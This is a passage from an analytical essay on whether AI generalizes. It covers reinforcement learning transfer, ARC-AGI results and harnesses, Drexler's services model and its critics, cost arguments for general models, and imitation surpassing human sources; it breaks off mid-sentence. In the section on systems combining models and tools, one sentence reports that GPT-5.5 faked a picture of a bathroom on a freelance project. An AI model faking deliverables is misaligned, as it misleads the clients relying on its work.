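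Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

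Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers were then using it, mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while imitating a stronger model could add new ones.

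Reliability may still matter a great deal for a chief executive. An AI that finds a good strategy once in 100 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt it was. But if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a model will still lack any skill it did not acquire in pretraining.

Results from longer training seem to weaken this conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some types of puzzle that the original had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the limit that Yue's team found, and proposes a curriculum that selects and orders problems to help the model reach harder ones. A model learns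 nothing from a hard problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its chances enough for learning to start.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the question easier to settle by inventing the skills they tested. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught a model functions that changed strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in succession. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practiced and to chain more than two functions. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a different kind of puzzle, provided the model already knew that puzzle's basic operations.

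So practice at combining skills can transfer to combinations the model was not trained on. The digit puzzles with zeros and ones had not settled whether this was possible. But the model already had every skill it needed, and each combination had one correct answer that a program could check.

### Whether more variety would be enough

Barnett and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning had generalized poorly up to mid-2025. They compare it with language processing before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each use. They predict that training on thousands of varied environments will produce models that can pick up entirely new tasks from a few examples, much as training on a large and varied collection of text gave GPT-3 that ability.

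Their main proposal for getting enough tasks is replication training, in which a model receives a detailed description of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Software is plentiful, and a computer can check the model's work by comparing the two programs' outputs. Replicating a large program would also give the model practice at working accurately for a long time and noticing its own mistakes.

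The regression experiments suggest a difficulty with this plan, since only models that had practiced widely varied tasks could handle new kinds of task. Copying a hundred thousand programs might only be practice at many tasks of one kind. Each comes with an exact description and an exact test of success, which most decisions in a company lack. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training will lead to full automation, and say that a model that excels at it may still be poor at high-level management.

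DeepSeek's work on V3.2 supports the general idea better than the specific proposal. In one experiment, the company trained a model only on artificial tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, that required it to use various tools. The model improved on three outside tests of tool use, while training limited to programming and web search did not improve scores on them. Variety helped, but the training tasks and the tests both involved using software tools to carry out requests.

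Sutskever is more pessimistic. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but models resemble the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

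Sutskever thinks this helps explain why models do so well on tests but make strange mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that, bring back the first. He says companies have teams that build new environments, and that these teams take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. A high score may then reflect practice on similar tasks. Patel suggested that the researchers are the ones really reward hacking, or gaming the score.

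The comparison with the students leaves out what the second one did before those 100 hours. Patel asked about this, and Sutskever answered only that such students have "it". Someone who starts competitive programming at 18 has already spent years learning to reason, plan and correct mistakes. Broad training might eventually give a model the same preparation, even if it takes far more data. Learning from little practice also matters less to a developer than to a student, because a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies. That is a good argument for programming, where 10,000 hours of practice are available, but it doesn't apply to jobs that offer only 100.

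Patel questioned the need for so many environments. He suggested that developers should instead look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. A month later, in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, he argued that training models to use particular web browsers and office programs is a sign that they cannot learn on the job, since people do not rehearse every program they might need.

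Patel's example was a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel agreed, but thought that training a separate model for each task like this would not be worthwhile, because her work includes many of these small tasks and each laboratory prepares its slides differently.

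The spending on environments is weaker evidence than he suggests. Even someone who could learn a spreadsheet program in an hour would benefit from already knowing it, and a company whose model has millions of users can easily justify teaching the model the program in advance. But Amodei's reply that Anthropic wants skills to generalize from its environments does not show how much they do. A better test would be to give a model and a person a program that neither has used, and compare how quickly they learn it.

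### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to this than most. The first were grid puzzles that Chollet designed around his view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The tests require almost no factual knowledge, only basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, keeps many of the puzzles hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, gives top scores only for hidden puzzles. It also reports that at least two people from the general public had solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, with no training.

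Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but they do not prevent practice on similar puzzles. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles from the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5% earlier that year. OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which Chollet had published for that purpose. Without results from an otherwise identical model that had never seen those puzzles, nobody could tell how much the practice had helped.

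A year later, Google's Gemini 3 used the right color names when reasoning about the puzzles, even though the puzzles represent colors as numbers and the foundation's prompt did not explain which number meant which color. The model's training data presumably contained many of these puzzles.

The current version gives players less information. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. People solved all 135 games. When the foundation introduced the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%.

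The scoring makes such low results easier to get. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level earns

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The standard for comparison was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level, although it solved it. Thinking does not count as an action. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, which is close to Ngo's criterion for generalization.

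### What a harness changes

GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. A harness shows the model the game's current state, passes on its actions, and controls what it can remember between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and to condense a long history instead of discarding it.

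| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Since the games and the model were the same, the gap mainly shows the value of memory. Astra could usually work out an unfamiliar game, but with the Standard harness it lost its train of thought after every move and had to reconstruct it from shorthand notes on positions, rules and planned moves.

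Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is the better one for comparing models. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports instead compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Losing its reasoning also lowered Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with settings similar to the Provider Adapter's, though the company may have used a different set of games.

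Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers suspect Astra's scores depend on heavy optimization of its prompts. ARC Prize describes only general ways of keeping and condensing information in the harness, so the objection is less serious than it would be if the harness contained advice about the games. Chollet similarly accepts settings that are open to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for the test, but rejects harnesses built around it.

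An experiment with Duke University shows why he rejects them. With a harness that people had designed for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The strategy the designers had supplied did not transfer.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is the best evidence so far against Sutskever's claim, because the model learned from less direct experience than people, at least in small games with fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. It still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are much simpler than the real world.

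Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list does not specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so these scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%.

### How much the models had practiced

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months. Better general reasoning could explain this, but so could training on similar games. The foundation published 25 demonstration games, which a developer could use as a guide to build thousands more.

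Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, beating the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and compares the result with one from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common elements before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

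The wider list of results also suggests that skill at one ARC-AGI test does not guarantee skill at the next. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 3.3% on the same tests. Models like these may have been trained heavily on the older puzzles. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a good memory, and it severely penalizes wasted actions, so even a model that understood both kinds of puzzle equally well could score much lower on it.

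Chollet's measure treats practice on similar games as part of what a model already knows when the test begins. Suppose Astra and a person each need 20 actions to learn a game, so they use the same amount of experience during the test, but Astra has already practiced on 5,000 similar games. Astra has still generalized in Ngo's sense, but only to another game of a familiar kind. The person may have played many games too. We can infer from these action counts how quickly each learns this kind of game, but very little about how either would manage a company.

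### Separating transfer from coverage

To distinguish transfer from wide coverage, researchers need tasks that they can show were absent from training, and they need to track how much the model practices on them. FLAN is a good template because its developers removed whole groups of related tasks from training. A developer today could train two copies of a pretrained model on the same large collection of environments, but leave out everything involving contracts for one copy.

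Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained model completes 20% of a set of contract tasks. After reinforcement learning, the copy that practiced contract tasks completes 60%, and the copy that didn't completes 50%. Then three-quarters of the improvement (30 of 40 points) did not require direct practice. If the second copy reached only 24%, that share would be a tenth, and the first copy's improvement would come mostly from direct practice. Both copies would still have seen contracts in pretraining, so the experiment measures only transfer from reinforcement learning, not performance on an entirely new subject.

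The researchers could then let the second copy practice on contracts and count the attempts it needs to reach 60%. Needing ten attempts rather than 100,000 would be encouraging for jobs with little training data. The researchers could also test Mechanize's prediction by repeating the experiment with collections of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments. If the prediction is right, the second copy should need fewer attempts as the variety of environments increases.

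Finding everything to remove would be difficult. An exercise in reviewing insurance claims may teach much of what a contract task requires, so the researchers would have to decide which exercises are similar enough to remove and publish that decision. The experiment would also be expensive at the scale of the leading models, and only their developers could run it. A cheaper alternative is for outsiders to keep a set of tasks private, as Ning does with his games, and compare each new model with the previous one. The model is then unlikely to have trained on those exact tasks, but without the developer's records nobody can tell how many similar ones it has practiced.

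## General capability from many specialized services

AI might become general through many systems that each do one kind of work, much as a large hospital can treat almost any illness although nobody who works there can treat them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that such a collection could eventually outperform people at any task without containing a general agent. His AI services model is the main alternative to Ngo's view.

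### Drexler's model

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a person or another program. For example, a service that translates phone calls might use another that turns speech into text. Drexler expects largely separate systems to handle language translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy, and each of these systems to use narrower ones.

A fixed collection of services would not be general, because someone could always ask for a service it lacked. Drexler's collection therefore includes services that develop new services. They work out what the client wants, suggest designs, build and test a system, and improve it after release. They do not need to have the capabilities they develop. He argues that this amounts to general intelligence, which he takes to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

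Drexler thinks this seems strange because learning and competence go together in people. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. But a brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two, since a training program can produce a translation system that then translates without learning anything more.

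Specialized services would reach superhuman ability by automating AI research. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing networks, benchmarks and chips. None of these tasks requires an AI that can do everything. As services take over more of them, research speeds up and produces better services, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler was writing for safety researchers who worried about a single self-improving agent, and he wanted to show that nobody needs to build one.

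Drexler's main evidence for dividing up the work comes from human organizations. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time, because none of the subjects depends much on the others. Drexler expected the same to hold for AI, and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all of human knowledge.

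### How services would meet a new task

Suppose a port wants an AI to find worn crane cables in photographs, and no service does this yet. In Drexler's model, the request might go through these steps:

1. A program converts the request into a list of numbers representing the kind of task (vision), the subject (cables), the output (a warning) and any limits on speed or cost. Each existing service has a similar list.
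2. The program looks for the services whose lists are closest to the request.
3. If a service matches well, it does the job.
4. If the best service is only a near match, such as one that finds cracks in bridges, a development service fine-tunes it on photographs of cables.
5. If nothing is close, the development service chooses a design and trains a new system, which takes more data and computation.
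6. If that fails, broader research services search for new designs, training methods and data.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. For lists scaled to length 1, a program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. In an invented example with two-number lists, if the request is (0.8, 0.6) and the bridge service is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A poetry service at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Real lists can contain thousands of numbers, but the search is still fast. Drexler describes a method that finds 100 close matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

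The difficult part is building a new service. The port can get more examples by photographing more cables, but a development service asked to automate a job with few examples would face the same shortage of data as human developers. Faster research does not produce the missing data, though it might produce methods that need less of it.

Fine-tuning a near match also resembles Ngo's approach, since Ngo counts it as generalization when a new AI starts with its parent's weights, as the cable service would. Drexler describes using one service in many contexts as a form of transfer learning. Drexler's model therefore allows for transfer, and much of his disagreement with Ngo is about whether general ability will belong to one system or be spread across many.

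### Hanson's many tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, arrived at a similar view from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason intelligence should be different. Living things and industries improve through many small changes, although academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple principles.

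Hanson points to the best locomotives of each period since about 1800. Their performance improved fairly smoothly, and even the biggest jumps accounted for only a small part of the total gain. Large ideas also usually need many smaller ones before they work well. He told AI Impacts that evidence of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, especially if human brains turned out to differ importantly in design from other primates' brains.

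Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) defends Drexler with an argument about companies. Making a part in-house tends to be better than buying it if the part needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller companies tend to be more efficient. Hanson says most scholars no longer share Marx and Engels's expectation that unregulated capitalism would produce a few giant monopolies. He suspects Drexler's critics of making a similar mistake about AI, and of forgetting how much internal structure large software systems need.

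Some tasks can belong together under Hanson's own rule, so the comparison with companies is inconclusive. If translation, summarizing and programming all use the same knowledge of language, developing them together may cost less than training a system for each.

Hanson's forecasts have a mixed record. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much too long after the progress since 2019. He had also debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, lists Cyc among the disagreements that are relatively easy to judge. Cyc is a project to build AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. Yudkowsky considered it unpromising, and the review puts Hanson on the other side.

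Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting ordinary text. This counts against building intelligence by entering facts one at a time, but not against Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many parts. If Michaud and colleagues are right that a language model learns thousands of small, separate skills, those parts may all exist inside a single network.

### Ngo's objections and Drexler's answers

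Ngo (2019) responded to the model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, after several conversations with Drexler. He doubted that many complex tasks could be split into separate parts, and gave the essay he was writing as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from reading and conversation, needed it in mind most of the time, and kept revising that impression as he wrote. He could not see how one service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote the essay.

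Ngo accepted that a general AI might have separate parts, but objected to requiring that people specify those parts or even understand how they interact. Systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with human-designed parts, and he thought this was because people do not know how best to organize thought. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument, which Hanson quotes. Shah expected services to come first because they need less computation, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

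Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same faculties for all their tasks. An accountant and an engineer both have to read, calculate and notice when a result makes no sense. If many services need these faculties, combining them in one system is probably more efficient. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be a general AI rather than a service.

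Drexler's report partly answers these objections. It describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks, known as experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialized in different aspects of grammar and meaning, which shows that a task that seems indivisible, such as translation, can be divided. The example also supports Ngo, because nobody designed the division; it emerged from training the system as a whole.

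Services can also share abilities by using the same lower-level services, so the accountant's AI and the engineer's AI could both rely on one that reads documents. A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translation service might benefit from knowing psychology, history and geophysics. He also thinks that if development services could quickly fill gaps in capability, it would be less urgent for any one system to cover a wide range of tasks.

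Someone or something would still have to combine the services. Ngo thought doing this well on new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator might itself be the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into services too. If so, their disagreement was about whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one.

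Despite these objections, Ngo was sympathetic to much of the forecast. He thought services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general AI, by which he meant a system at least as good as any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

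Ngo wrote this in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. It is consistent with his 2020 prediction that generalization would reach the hardest jobs first, because "most" jobs can exclude the few with the least data, such as a chief executive's. A general AI could also learn one of those jobs long before it was better than people at nearly everything.

### Drexler's later review

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his model in light of language models. A single general technology could translate, summarize, answer medical questions, write code and help search the internet, whereas he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. He admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated than a collection of services, though he did not consider it decisive. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought.

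Drexler still thought the abstract model fit reality well. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs by training them on specialized text, fine-tuning them, using reinforcement learning or writing a suitable prompt, which made them cheaper and more reliable for those jobs. He concluded that general capabilities can support specialized roles and make specialization easier. He also knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to an equally capable organization of task-focused ones.

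This was Drexler's judgment of his own forecast, and his model can fit very different outcomes. A translation program and a separate coding program provide two services, but so does one language model that does both. Ngo had complained in 2019 that the notion of a service was fuzzy. Ngo's own distinction depends on how a system acquired its abilities, and language models acquired many of theirs through broad pretraining. Their success therefore supports Drexler's view of how people would use AI more than his expectation of how developers would build it.

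### What each additional task costs

Also in 2023, Matthew Barnett, one of the people behind Mechanize, gave an economic argument for building a general model first. He thought Drexler's report left the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Suppose this costs $1 trillion per task, so that ten tasks cost $10 trillion. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion to create and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost only

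$999 billion + 10 × $1 billion = $1.009 trillion.

The saving depends on cheap adaptation. Let G be the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to a task, and S the cost of training a separate system. For n tasks, the general model is cheaper if

G + na < nS.

As long as a is less than S, this happens once n is greater than G ÷ (S − a). Keeping Barnett's other figures and changing only the cost of adaptation gives these results:

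| Adaptation cost per task | Total for 10 tasks | Total for 100 tasks | General model is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.009 trillion | $1.099 trillion | 2 tasks |
| $500 billion | $5.999 trillion | $50.999 trillion | 2 tasks |
| $900 billion | $9.999 trillion | $90.999 trillion | 10 tasks |
| $950 billion | $10.499 trillion | $95.999 trillion | 20 tasks |

If adaptation costs $900 billion per task, the general model saves only $1 billion over ten tasks. If it costs $1 trillion or more, the general model never saves money. In practice, the cost would vary by task and would probably be lowest for tasks that resemble what the model learned in pretraining. A developer might therefore adapt a general model to write contracts but train a separate system to forecast the weather.

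Adaptation costs also affect how suddenly automation arrives. If developers spent $1 trillion a year on separate systems, they would automate one task a year. With Barnett's general model, they would automate one task in the first year and 1,000 in the second. If adapting the model to each task cost $500 billion, they would automate only about two tasks a year once they had the model.

Barnett concluded that automation could come in one large lump, contrary to Hanson's expectations. He acknowledged that generality increases by degrees, as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks.

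Barnett still expected many AIs to be specialized, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Suppose a general model can translate a page for 1 cent, and a smaller version that costs $90,000 to make can do it for 0.1 cents. The smaller version pays for itself after 10 million pages. A large translation company might reach that number quickly, but a law firm that translates only its own contracts probably never would. Barnett thought a chief executive's job, by contrast, might benefit from as much generality as possible.

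These specialists would start as copies of a general model, so their existence would not show that direct training was enough to produce them. Barnett expected most important AIs to descend from a few such models, so a flaw in one could spread to many services. Systems with the same ancestor may also make the same mistakes, which is a problem for Drexler's hope that independent AIs could check one another's work.

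### Systems that combine models and tools

Many recent systems combine general models with specialized components. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Other examples include Waymo's driverless cars and the AI agents that attempted the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

These arrangements resemble Drexler's services, but in the freelance projects a general model coordinated the work. It interpreted the client's instructions, chose the programs and decided what to do with the results, much as Ngo had expected a coordinator to do. Adding tools did not guarantee that the model would use them well. GPT-5.5, for example, faked a picture of a bathroom.

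Specialization can also occur inside a single model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Like the translation system that Drexler described, it sends each token to a few of its many experts, which reduces the computation needed to run the model. The experts learn together from the same broad data, though, so they are not separately trained services.

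### The 2026 case for specialization

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop aiming for AGI. Their coauthors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models. They say that even people don't have general intelligence. For example, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only compared with other people, since computers play far better. People are good at the kinds of task that mattered to their ancestors' survival, and tend not to notice how many other tasks there are.

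Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. An AI with this ability could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly an AI learns new skills, which they think is more practical than testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks.

Their argument for specialists relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every continuation of a sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, no method can predict the next digit better than chance. A method can do well only if it suits the problems it faces. They add that a system with limited resources can devote less to each task if it covers many, and that learning one task can interfere with another. They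 doubt that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist like AlphaFold.

The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. They involve the same physical world and often the same languages, so one method can exploit their similarities. The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it depends on whether tasks help or hinder one another. In Google's FLAN experiments, training on many tasks made small models worse at new tasks but improved the largest model. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

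They also think the field depends too heavily on models that generate one token after another, because errors can accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of getting every token right is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. But the formula assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer. A model that checks its work, as o3 did in programming contests, can recover. Success on longer projects depends on how often a model detects its mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

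Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's view of human intelligence in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He argued that brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even if this is true, an AI with only the human range of abilities could still do every job people do now.

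*AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a Machine Learning Times column that first appeared in Forbes, calls the paper's proposal a much-needed change of direction for the industry. One of the paper's authors had brought the paper to the columnist's attention.

The proposal is closer to Ngo's approach than its emphasis on specialization suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to acquire generic knowledge from unlabeled data and build a model of the world that helps it plan and adapt to new tasks. An AI that used this knowledge and model to learn a new job quickly would be generalizing in Ngo's sense, even if it then did only that job.

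## Whether AI far exceeding humans depends on generalization

The second-species argument starts from the premise that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. This could mean any of three things:

- One system outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task.
- AI systems together outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, though each may do only a few.
- One system can take up any new task and come to outperform people at it.

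Ngo requires a superintelligence to do better than all of humanity, but he does not specify how many systems may share the work. His phrase "generalisable cognitive skills" is closest to the claim about new tasks.

### What each claim requires

A single system could in principle outperform people at nearly everything without any transfer between tasks. Developers could train 10,000 separate programs and put them behind one interface, or train one large network on 10,000 unrelated tasks. But developers would have trouble with tasks that have little training data, so in practice a single system probably needs transfer.

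If the standard allows different systems to do different tasks, transfer matters less, because developers can train for each remaining task in whatever way works. Drexler's services would meet this standard. Ngo also expects superintelligence to be a group, but his group would consist of copies of one general AI that divide up difficult work and learn from one another's discoveries. Copying a program does not by itself let it do new tasks, so the group can handle harder work than a single copy only because each copy is general enough to break a task into parts and cooperate with the others.

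Whether AI needs generalization to far exceed humans at new tasks depends on how much practice it gets. AlphaZero's method learned chess, Go and shogi with no transfer between them, because it could play as many games as it needed. Where practice is scarce, a system needs either transfer or a method that can learn from very few examples without earlier training. The same would apply to Gleave's narrow AIs that train other narrow AIs.

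Transfer is not sufficient for any of the three claims:

| Claim | Is transfer necessary? | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One system outperforms people at nearly everything | Not in principle, but probably for low-data tasks | Skills above human level |
| AI systems together do so | No, if developers can eventually train directly for every task | Skills above human level and a way to coordinate the systems |
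| One system can take up any new task | Yes where practice is scarce, unless someone finds a far more efficient learning method | The ability to improve past human level after learning the task |

### Timing and order

Because Ngo allows that direct training might eventually reach superhuman performance too, his claim is mainly about which approach gets there first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning a job directly takes 10 million records and the world produces 50,000 useful ones a year. Developers would have to wait 200 years for enough records to train directly. If transfer cuts the requirement to 10,000 records, they would have enough after about ten weeks. But if better learning methods halve the requirement every two years, they would have enough after about nine years even without transfer, because the requirement would have fallen to about 442,000 records and the world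 would have produced 450,000.

The wait could be longer if old records lose their value, as a chief executive's records probably do. If records stay useful for only five years, developers never have more than 250,000 useful ones. They would have to wait almost 11 years for learning methods to improve enough, and if the methods stopped improving before then, direct training would never work. Superhuman AI requires transfer only when useful data cannot accumulate, nobody can build an adequate simulator, and learning methods stop improving too soon.

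Transfer has more influence on the order in which abilities arrive. If it is weak, AI could far exceed people at programming and mathematics for years before it could run a company or a government, whereas strong transfer should shorten that gap. The order matters because much of AI research is programming, and programs can check some of its results. Direct training might therefore produce AI that is very good at AI research, which could then help develop the simulators and learning methods that the remaining jobs require. If so, weak transfer would delay superhuman chief executives by less than one would expect from the shortage of business data.

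### Breadth without height

Even if transfer worked perfectly, a model trained on human text might do every task only as well as the people who wrote the text. Ngo gives separate reasons to expect AI to surpass humans: transistors pass signals about four million times as fast as neurons, artificial networks could be much larger than brains, and evolution has had little time to select for modern skills such as mathematics.

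Speed and copying might not be enough to meet Ngo's standard. If each copy of a human-level AI did the work of 50 people, it would take 160 million copies to match the labor of 8 billion people. Some problems also do not get much easier with more workers of the same ability.

Imitation alone can slightly exceed human performance, at least in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers on game records from the website Lichess, each using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the rules or shown the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

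The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third model did not exceed the players it was trained on.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is

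0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) ≈ 73%,

and at 0.001, which Zhang and colleagues used for their best results, it is almost 100%.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of its sources, because its expected performance is an average of theirs. At low temperatures, the model in effect takes a vote among the players, which helps only if they make different mistakes. If 60% of the players made the same mistake, a model at low temperature would make it every time.

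Most of the benefit came from a few important positions. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the vote removes many of these blunders.

This may also explain why the third model did not improve on its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. As players improve, many of them may share the errors that remain. Moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions.

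A rating of 1500 is also far below the best people and programs. The researchers warn that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts can't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study three ways a model can surpass everyone it learned from. One is by removing random errors. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right, because only the correct answers agreed with one another.

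Another way is to rely on different people for different subjects. A chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law because cryptographers wrote much of the text about one and lawyers much of the text about the other. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can outperform both only if the average of

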